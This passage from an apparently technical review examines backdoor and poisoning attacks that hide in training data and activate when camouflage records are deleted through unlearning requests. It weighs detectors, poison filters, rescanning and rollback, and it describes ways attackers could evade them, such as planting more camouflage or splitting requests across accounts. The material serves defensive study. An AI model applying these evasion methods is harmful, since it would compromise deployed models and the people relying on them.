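Each measure was judged by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen malicious record a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

When the attacker could change the pixels without limit, most of the measures had an AUROC above 0.7. When the attacker kept the changes small, AUROC often dropped well below 0.5, because the altered pictures were closer to the originals than the recompressed ones were. LPIPS went from highly effective to the weakest of the six. As an invented example, if recompression moves a picture a distance of 3 from the stored copy and the attacker's changes move it a distance of 1, any threshold loose enough to accept the honest user also accepts the attacker.

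An owner who has kept the training data can avoid this problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues suggest using the uploaded picture only to find the closest stored one, and then unlearning the stored picture, so the altered pixels never enter the update. A platform that shows users a list of their past uploads could let them select what to delete from it.

The requester can still choose a harmful combination of genuine records. Huang, Liu and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 images and used gradient ascent to unlearn each set separately. After unlearning the most damaging set, the model misclassified 30.9 per cent of the retained data, compared with 3.8 per cent for a normal set. An attacker would struggle to find such a set without a good copy of the model.

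None of these checks can stop a preconditioned attack, because the owner has stored the camouflage samples exactly as the attacker submitted them. Looking up the stored copy even helps the attacker a little, since the owner will delete the right record even if the attacker has kept only a recompressed version.

### Looking for camouflage

If the records are genuine, the owner has to check whether they look like camouflage. Zhang and colleagues, whose attack marks poison samples with a faint white square and camouflage samples with a brighter one, proposed two detectors for this. Both use only the model's outputs and run before any retraining, so they need little computation. Neither requires the owner to know the trigger or the attacker's target class.

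The first detector, model uncertainty, relies on the conflict between poison and camouflage, which should leave the model less sure about a camouflage sample than about an ordinary training picture. For each record in the request, the owner runs the current model, takes the probability $P_c$ that it gives to each class $c$, and computes the Gini impurity:

$$1-\sum_c P_c^2.$$

If a model gives an ordinary cat picture probabilities of 0.98 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of two other classes, the impurity is about 0.04. If it gives a camouflage sample 0.60 for "cat", 0.38 for the attacker's class and 0.02 for a third class, the impurity is about 0.50. The owner refuses to delete any record whose impurity is above a chosen threshold.

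The second detector, sub-model similarity, works only with SISA because it compares the models for different shards. A camouflage sample is in just one shard. The model for that shard has learned the sample's correct label, but the other models have not seen the sample and were trained on shards that contain other poison. The owner computes the standard deviation of the probabilities that the models give to the correct class. Despite the detector's name, a high value means that the models disagree. For example, if five models give an ordinary picture 0.97, 0.93, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, and a camouflage sample 0.95, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, the standard deviations are about 0.01 and 0.25.

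Zhang and colleagues tested both detectors on equal numbers of clean and camouflage samples. The table shows AUROC for the white-square attack before the owner deleted anything.

| Data set | Model uncertainty, one model | Model uncertainty, 5 shards | Sub-model similarity, 5 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.836 | 0.712 | 0.853 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.767 | 0.652 | 0.837 |
| GTSRB | 0.836 | 0.645 | 0.763 |
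| CIFAR-10 | 0.919 | 0.789 | 0.820 |

Model uncertainty worked even better against their attack on a single picture, with an AUROC between 0.909 and 1 without sharding. They did not test sub-model similarity on that attack because they expected it to do poorly. If even the sub-model trained on a camouflage sample is unsure about it, the sub-models may not disagree much.

Sharding weakened both detectors. Model uncertainty probably worked less well because an attacker who faces more shards plants more camouflage, so each model trains on about as many camouflage samples but fewer ordinary pictures, and learns the camouflage better. The AUROC of sub-model similarity averaged 0.812 across three to nine shards, falling from about 0.85 with three to 0.77 with nine. Models trained on less data disagree more often about ordinary pictures too.

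The detectors usually improved as more camouflage was deleted, because less remained to counteract the poison. On MNIST without sharding, the AUROC of model uncertainty rose from 0.836 to 0.962 once 80 per cent of the camouflage was gone, but by then the backdoor already worked on 59 per cent of triggered images.

The clean samples in these tests were randomly selected training pictures, and honest requests may be different. People may be more likely to ask to delete blurred, mislabelled or unusual pictures, which also make a model uncertain. If so, the detectors would wrongly flag a larger share of honest requests than they did in the tests. The detectors also have nothing to detect when the forget set is clean, as in UNCLEAN.

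### The detectors against UBA-Inf

Huang and colleagues tested both detectors on UBA-Inf, in which the attacker adjusts the camouflage samples' pixels to suppress the backdoor more strongly. For model uncertainty, they set the threshold so that 90 per cent of clean records would pass. They do not give the equivalent figure for sub-model similarity. The table shows ASR after the owner deleted every camouflage sample that the detector let through.

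| Data set | Full retraining, no detector | Full retraining, model uncertainty | SISA, 3 shards, no detector | SISA, 3 shards, sub-model similarity | SISA, 5 shards, no detector | SISA, 5 shards, sub-model similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 73.2% | 100.0% | 92.1% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| MNIST | 100.0% | 90.2% | 100.0% | 23.0% | 100.0% | 59.9% |
| GTSRB | 99.9% | 86.9% | 100.0% | 1.7% | 100.0% | 55.4% |
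| TinyImageNet | 92.3% | 81.4% | 87.7% | 77.2% | 82.5% | 76.5% |

Screening requests by model uncertainty did little to stop the attack, since the model was nearly as confident about the camouflage as about clean pictures. The detector was even less effective with approximate unlearning. When the owner used PUMA on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 80.4 per cent with or without it. The attack success rate still exceeded 80 per cent in only 6 of the 12 combinations of data set and unlearning method tested, although Huang and colleagues write that it did so in most cases.

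Sub-model similarity did much better on MNIST and GTSRB, especially with three shards. One GTSRB result is odd, though, because refusing to delete the camouflage should have left ASR near its pre-deletion level of 23.3 per cent, but it fell to 1.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues argue that real services use more than five shards, which would favour the attacker, but they did not test more than five. Extra shards also reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

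The CIFAR-10 result for model uncertainty suggests that a weak detector would be more useful if the owner counted the flags across a whole request. The ASR of 73.2 per cent is close to the 70.6 per cent that UBA-Inf reached when the owner deleted only 80 per cent of the camouflage, so the detector probably blocked a little under a fifth of the 200 samples, or about 36. An honest request for 200 pictures would have about 20 flagged. If the flags were independent, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{200\times0.1\times0.9}$, or about 4.2, so an honest request would be very unlikely to produce 36 flags.

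An owner might therefore learn more from the number of flags in a request than from any single record. This is a rough estimate, and neither team tested the idea. One person's pictures often resemble each other, so an honest request could also have many flags. An attacker could evade the count by splitting the request across several accounts.

### Comparing gradients within a class

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models Against Malicious Unlearning Attacks* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposes another kind of filter, which drops records whose gradients differ from those of the rest of their class. Ordinary pictures of cats, for example, should push the model's parameters in broadly similar directions, whereas a manipulated cat picture may push them in a different direction.

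Huang and colleagues describe the method as medoid optimisation. A medoid is the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the others. Suppose four records labelled "cat" have gradients $(1,0.1)$, $(0.9,0)$, $(1.1,-0.1)$ and $(0.9,1.2)$. The first is the medoid. The second and third are within 0.23 of it, but the fourth is 1.1 away, so a filter of this kind would drop it. Real gradients have millions of components and vary widely within a class. An unusual but honest picture can also be an outlier.

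Camouflage might stand out in such a comparison because it is meant to produce a gradient that opposes the poison. However, if the attacker plants many similar samples in one class, the samples may form their own group and no longer look isolated. Huang and colleagues report that UBA-Inf can bypass this filter, but they note that the filter was meant for a somewhat different threat, in which the attacker perturbs training records.

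### An attacker who knows the detector

UBA-Inf evaded the model uncertainty detector, although nothing in its design accounts for that detector. Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows the owner's defence could add it as a constraint when creating the camouflage, but they did not try this. Zhang and colleagues tested their detectors only on their own attack.

An attacker may have a simpler way to evade screening based on model uncertainty, which is to plant more camouflage samples. This should make the model more confident about those samples, and it also hides the backdoor better. The results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. Their detector did best on CIFAR-10, where they planted one camouflage sample for every three poison samples, and less well on the other data sets, where they planted two or three for every poison sample. The data sets differ in other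 ways too, so this is only suggestive. With more camouflage, the attacker would also have to get more records deleted.

The original evaluations of the newer defences against FedMUA (2025) and the Proxy Unlearning Attack (2026) also did not include an attacker who knows about the defence.

### Ten malicious requests among ten thousand

A fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare, even if the attacker doesn't try to evade it. For example, if 10 of a provider's 10,000 deletion requests are malicious, a detector that catches 70 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the honest ones would flag 7 malicious requests and 1,998 honest ones. These numbers are invented, but a detector with an AUROC slightly above 0.8, like those of Zhang and colleagues, could have such error rates.

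| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Honest | 1,998 | 7,992 | 9,990 |
| Total | 2,005 | 7,995 | 10,000 |

Only 7 of the 2,005 flagged requests are malicious. If each review takes an employee 15 minutes, the provider must pay for about 500 hours of work, and the reviewer may still miss the seven because their pictures are correctly labelled. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag only 0.07 per cent of honest requests while catching 70 per cent of malicious ones. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

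If the provider refuses every flagged request, it turns away 1,998 honest people to stop seven attackers. Someone who wanted a photograph of their child removed from a face-recognition system would be left with a company that still has the photograph and still uses a model trained on it. They would have to complain to a regulator or go to court, and many people would give up. People with unusual records, such as scans of a rare disease, would probably be refused more often because the model is less certain about those records.

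The provider would also be in a weak legal position. European law requires it to prove that a request it refuses is unfounded or excessive, and a flag that is wrong 285 times out of 286 is little evidence of either. If the provider gave its real reason for refusing, an actual attacker would learn that the company has a detector and that this camouflage failed to evade it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest granting a flagged request instead of refusing it, then scanning the updated model for a backdoor. In this example, the provider would run 2,005 scans instead of 10,000, and no honest person would lose the right to erasure, but three of the ten malicious requests would go through without a scan.

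## Inspecting data before training and the model after deletion

An owner can grant every deletion request and still stop a planted attack. The surest way is to remove the poison samples before training, because deleting the camouflage then does no harm. If some poison remains, the outcome depends on how the owner carries out the deletion, how much data the owner leaves out when training the next model, and whether the owner tests that model before release.

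### Removing the poison

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduces a filter called EPIC that works well against gradient matching, the technique Di and colleagues use to make their poison. Yang and colleagues searched 500 poison images for the smallest group that still made the attack succeed. For a network trained from scratch, that group was only 8 per cent of the images, or about 40. Small pixel changes can bring the gradients of only a few images close to that of the mislabelled target. During training, the gradients of those few images move away from the rest of their class and, because each takes a different path, from one another.

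EPIC removes such isolated records during training. The owner trains normally for 10 to 30 epochs. Every few epochs after that, it picks medoids (records with central gradients) within each class, assigns every record to the nearest medoid, and drops any medoid that is alone in its group. Suppose six pictures labelled "bird" have gradients of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.0, 3.1 and 7.0, simplified to single numbers. With three medoids, the first three pictures form one group and the next two form another. The sixth is alone in its group, so the owner drops it.

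The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with 1 per cent poison. The percentage after "EPIC" is the share of the data chosen as medoids.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral Signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 3 h 22 min |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% | 2 h 33 min |
| Differentially private training | 2% | 80.71% | 1 h 23 min |
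| EPIC, 10% | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 20% | 1.0% | 89.71% | 1 h 35 min |
| EPIC, 30% | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1 h 28 min |

EPIC with 10 per cent medoids gives the best balance, although it raises the error rate from about 5 to 7.5 per cent and makes training take 41 per cent longer. This test limited pixel changes to 8, whereas Di and colleagues allow up to 16. In a smaller test with a limit of 16 and 40 epochs, EPIC cut the success rate from 90 per cent to 10 per cent or zero, depending on the number of medoids. It was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor built on gradient matching, whose success rate fell from 78.5 to 11.6 per cent.

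Di and colleagues concede that EPIC may stop their attack, but they did not test it. They describe it as newer than their own paper, but Yang and colleagues had presented it at a conference in 2022, before the first version of *Hidden Poison* came out that December. Switching to Bullseye Polytope would not help an attacker much, since EPIC cut that attack's success rate from 86 to 1 per cent when the owner retrained only the final layer.

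Later work shows that EPIC can greatly reduce accuracy when data is scarce. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024), De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini trained a final layer on 50 images per class, 14 per cent of them poisoned. EPIC stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89.5 per cent to between 70 and 74 per cent with the two smaller medoid settings, and to 33 per cent or less with the largest. Yang and colleagues saw no such loss in their final-layer test, which used all 50,000 training images.

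De Gaspari and colleagues' filter uses a pretrained network. For each picture, it records the mean and variance of the activations at several layers, then finds the class whose average values are closest. If that class differs from the picture's label, the owner drops the picture. In tests where gradient-matching poison always worked without a defence, the filter lowered the success rate to an average of 4 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. It does not yet work for networks trained from scratch.

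This result also casts doubt on Di and colleagues' claim that filters based on a network's internal representations will not remove their planted images. They based the claim on a plot from one successful attack, without running a filter. In that plot, the planted images lay about as far from their class average as clean ones did.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) also reports detecting gradient-matching poison on CIFAR-10 while discarding little good data. Its evaluation compares a training set with a poisoned version of it, but an owner who has always collected data from strangers may have no clean version.

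Nobody seems to have tested these filters on data that contains camouflage as well as poison. The consequences of a mistake on such data would depend heavily on which planted records the filter missed.

| The filter removes | Before the deletion request | After the deletion request |
|---|---|---|
| neither | dormant | active |
| only the camouflage | active | active |
| only the poison | harmless | harmless |
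| both | harmless | harmless |

A filter that removes only the camouflage activates the attack, though at a time the attacker did not choose. With *Hidden Poison*, a filter seems more likely to remove only the poison and leave the camouflage. The poison consists of pictures of birds, altered to make the model classify a deer as "bird". De Gaspari and colleagues found that such pictures come to resemble the target's class, which conflicts with their labels. The camouflage consists of deer labelled "deer", so it should produce no such conflict. The clean-label backdoor by Zhao and colleagues might get past this filter, because its trigger has almost no effect on a clean network.

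An attacker who knows about EPIC could try to make poison samples whose gradients form a group. Yang and colleagues think this would be difficult, but they report no test. Filters can also miss planted records that are not poison in the usual sense. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024), the attacker condenses information about the data into a small set of specially made but benign records, and every poison detector tested missed them.

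### Unlearning methods that leave traces

If the poison is still in the data, an unlearning method that fails to remove the camouflage's influence may keep the attack dormant. There is good evidence that many methods leave such influence behind. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with *Hidden Poison*, tested eight approximate methods, each with up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training. The researchers poisoned image classifiers and a small language model, GPT-2, then used each method to try to unlearn every poison sample. None matched retraining in both accuracy and removal of the poison across all the attacks.

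The results varied with the attack. In one test, 1,250 poison samples lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 69.6 per cent. Further training on the remaining data raised it to 86.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent of a retrained model. The same method usually failed against gradient-matching poison. Gradient ascent weakened that poison on a ResNet-18 but not the corresponding GPT-2 attack, and in the accuracy test it reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The paper's text describes SCRUB as failing completely against poison that lowers accuracy, but its table shows SCRUB restoring accuracy to 84.2 per cent. In *MUBox*'s tests, a method called PGU stopped preserving accuracy when the number of mislabelled records to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

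Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. In experiments with simple linear classifiers, poisoned records shifted the parameters further than the same number of ordinary records did, so a short update could not undo the shift. The shift was also nearly perpendicular to the gradients of clean data, which would explain why further training on clean records does not reverse it.

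They also devised a test for leftover influence. Before training, the tester adds random noise $\xi$ to some images and keeps a record of it. After the deletion, the tester takes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels of each original image and computes

$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model retains nothing of the noisy images, these values average about 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With 750 images, the average should be within about 0.07 of zero in 95 per cent of such tests, so an average of 0.15 would be strong evidence of leftover influence. Most of the eight methods passed a standard membership inference test, but this one revealed traces that it had missed.

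All these experiments involved deleting the poison, whereas a camouflaged attack requires deleting the camouflage that hides it. Di and colleagues make both the poison and the camouflage by gradient matching, so a method that can't remove one may also fail to remove the other. The target would then keep its correct label after the request. This is an inference, and it does not hold for every method. Further training on data that still contains the poison but no camouflage might slowly activate the attack. First-order updates, a form of gradient ascent, have already activated several camouflaged backdoors.

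Leftover influence is also a poor defence because it undermines honest deletion requests. A method that leaves the influence of 300 camouflage pictures in the model probably leaves some influence from an honest user's photographs too, even though the owner has told that user the photographs are gone. The protection lasts only until the owner next trains from scratch on data that still contains the poison but not the camouflage. If the owner discovers the poison, these results are a reason to retrain without it rather than rely on an approximate update.

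### Perfect retraining is not a security guarantee

Full retraining satisfies the honest requester, but it activates a camouflaged attack and can also expose other people's data. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this exposure with a median. Suppose a service publishes the median age of five people aged 21, 30, 42, 55 and 63, which is 42. The 63-year-old then asks for deletion. With four people left, the service uses the lower of the two middle values and publishes 30, the exact age of someone who made no request.

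A median reveals somebody's value even before a deletion, so they also give an example in which the original statistic can be kept private. The attacker plants many copies of every possible value, always in multiples of three. The service publishes an approximate count of the values whose number of copies leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The number of copies of 17 leaves remainder 1 if one other person holds that value and 0 if nobody else does, so 17 is not counted in either case. The attacker then has two copies of 17 deleted. The remainder becomes 2 if the other person's record exists and 1 if it does not, so the count rises only if the record exists.

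By doing this for many values at once, the attacker learns how many of them other people hold. Deleting a third copy of each value resets the count for the next question. With enough questions, the attacker can reconstruct nearly all the data, even from approximate counts. This version needs a huge number of planted records, but a refined version needs very few. The service follows the rule of perfect retraining at every step.

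Cohen and colleagues propose instead that deletions should reveal nothing about the remaining records beyond what the first published result and the deleted records already reveal. An exact sum meets this rule, because anyone who knows the original total and the deleted number can subtract to get the new total.

That rule protects privacy, but it would not stop a camouflaged attack. In the earlier linear example of label flipping, the model consisted of two sums, $w$ and $b$. Deleting the camouflage sample, with input 9 and label $+1$, changes $w$ from 10 to 1 and $b$ from 0 to $-1$. This deletion reveals nothing new about the other records, but it makes the model misclassify the target.

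### Leaving out everything the requester contributed

Retraining without any data from the requester's account should defeat a camouflaged attack if the poison also came from that account. This expectation is based on how the attacks work, and the papers on them do not seem to have tested it.

The owner can exclude the rest of the user's uploads from future training without deleting them. A photo platform, for example, could delete the 50 pictures a user named and leave the other 2,000 in the user's album, but stop training on them. The owner loses some training data, and if some groups request deletion more often than others, the model may become less accurate for those groups.

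Unlearning the poison and the camouflage together works best with full retraining. Under a first-order update, their gradients would partly cancel, so the model might stay close to its dormant state. That would keep the backdoor from activating but would not remove it.

Excluding all of an account's data fails if the attacker keeps the poison in a second account. The owner could look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or upload times, but would also exclude the data of families and colleagues who share a computer.

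Finding most of the accounts may not be enough either. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1 per cent of the training data was harmful, and retraining without 80 per cent of the harmful records did not remove the damage. An owner who identified four of an attacker's five equally sized accounts could get the same result.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) weakens parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. It removed a BadNets backdoor even though the owner had identified only a tenth of the poison. Schoepf improved on SSD and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. Both methods still require the owner to find some of the poison first. Camouflage samples for a backdoor also carry the trigger, so it would be worth testing whether SSD weakens the backdoor when the forget set contains only camouflage.

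### Scanning again after each deletion

A model that passed a backdoor scan before a deletion may fail one afterwards, when the camouflage no longer suppresses the trigger. *ReVeil* compares two poisoned models and shows that the one trained without camouflage focused on the trigger, while the one trained with camouflage spread its attention across the image. A clean scan before the request therefore provides little evidence about the updated model.

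Direct tests of scanners on activated models are hard to find, but scanner results for ordinary backdoors apply to a fully retrained model, because it learns from clean data and poison just like a model that never had camouflage. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse found all four uncamouflaged backdoors. Those results do not apply to approximate updates, which can leave the model in a different state.

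Scanners that look for triggers would still miss the attack in *Hidden Poison*, because it has no trigger. Comparing the old and new models' answers on recent uploads might miss it too, because retraining changes some answers anyway and the attacker has no reason to upload the target picture before the attack is active. A better check would be for the owner to run both models for a while and have a person review any new upload that the old model classifies as unsafe and the new one as safe. This could catch the politician's picture, but the owner would still be using a model influenced by the deleted records.

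Frequent scanning also produces false alarms. If a scanner wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models, an owner who releases a new model every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. A detector applied to every request would produce far more cases to review.

### Trial deletions and batches

The owner can run the deletion on a copy of the model and release the copy only if it passes the tests. Accuracy alone is not a good test. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with first-order updates, deleting random clean records lowered accuracy almost as much as deleting camouflage. Under full retraining, accuracy may not change at all. A second trial that deletes the same number of random records would give the owner a baseline for the scanner's results, but it would require another update and scan.

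These trials are slow if the owner retrains from scratch, which Marchant and colleagues describe as computationally demanding. If a training run takes 45 minutes, as it did for Di and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, trying 200 requests separately would take 150 hours. Trying them as one batch would take 45 minutes and require only one scan. Weekly batches would usually fit within the GDPR's one-month limit for responding, though the duty to erase "without undue delay" could still require faster action.

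Under full retraining, batching does not stop the attack or show which request caused a problem. Suppose a batch of 64 requests fails the scan and only one is malicious. The owner can find it in six rounds by retraining without the records in half of the requests, checking whether the problem remains, and continuing with the half that contains the malicious request.

This search may fail if the attacker spread the camouflage over many accounts, because each half of the batch would remove only about half of it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, removing half of the camouflage raised the attack success rate only from 22 to 33 per cent, so both halves might pass a scan that the full batch failed. The owner would have to conclude that the requests were harmful together but could not blame any one of them.

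### Rollback and evidence

If a problem appears after release, the quickest response is to restore the previous model. That suppresses the attack but brings back the influence of every record deleted since that version, including those of honest users. Rollback may be acceptable for a moderation filter that contains no personal data, but is much harder to justify for a face-recognition model. It also leaves the poison in the training set, so the next full retraining will activate the attack again.

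A better repair is to remove the poison but keep the deletions. If the owner can date the first suspicious upload, it can retrain on data from before that date, leaving out everything users have since asked it to delete. The new model would lack recent data, but honest users' deleted data would stay deleted.

An investigator looking for the poison would want to see the deleted records, but keeping copies conflicts with the request to erase them. European law may allow an owner to keep disputed records for a legal claim, but a general archive of deleted pictures would defeat the purpose of deletion. The owner could examine the records before erasing them and keep only the number of pictures, their classes, the upload dates and the detector scores. If this log identifies an account, it may itself be personal data, so it needs a legal basis and a time limit.

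The attack works only if the poison is still in the training data, so the remaining records are important evidence even when the deleted ones are unavailable. If a scan of the activated model recovers an approximate trigger, the owner can search the remaining records for that pattern. For an attack on a single picture, the owner can look for records whose gradients point in the same direction as the gradient of that picture with its wrong label, because the attacker made the poison to match that direction.
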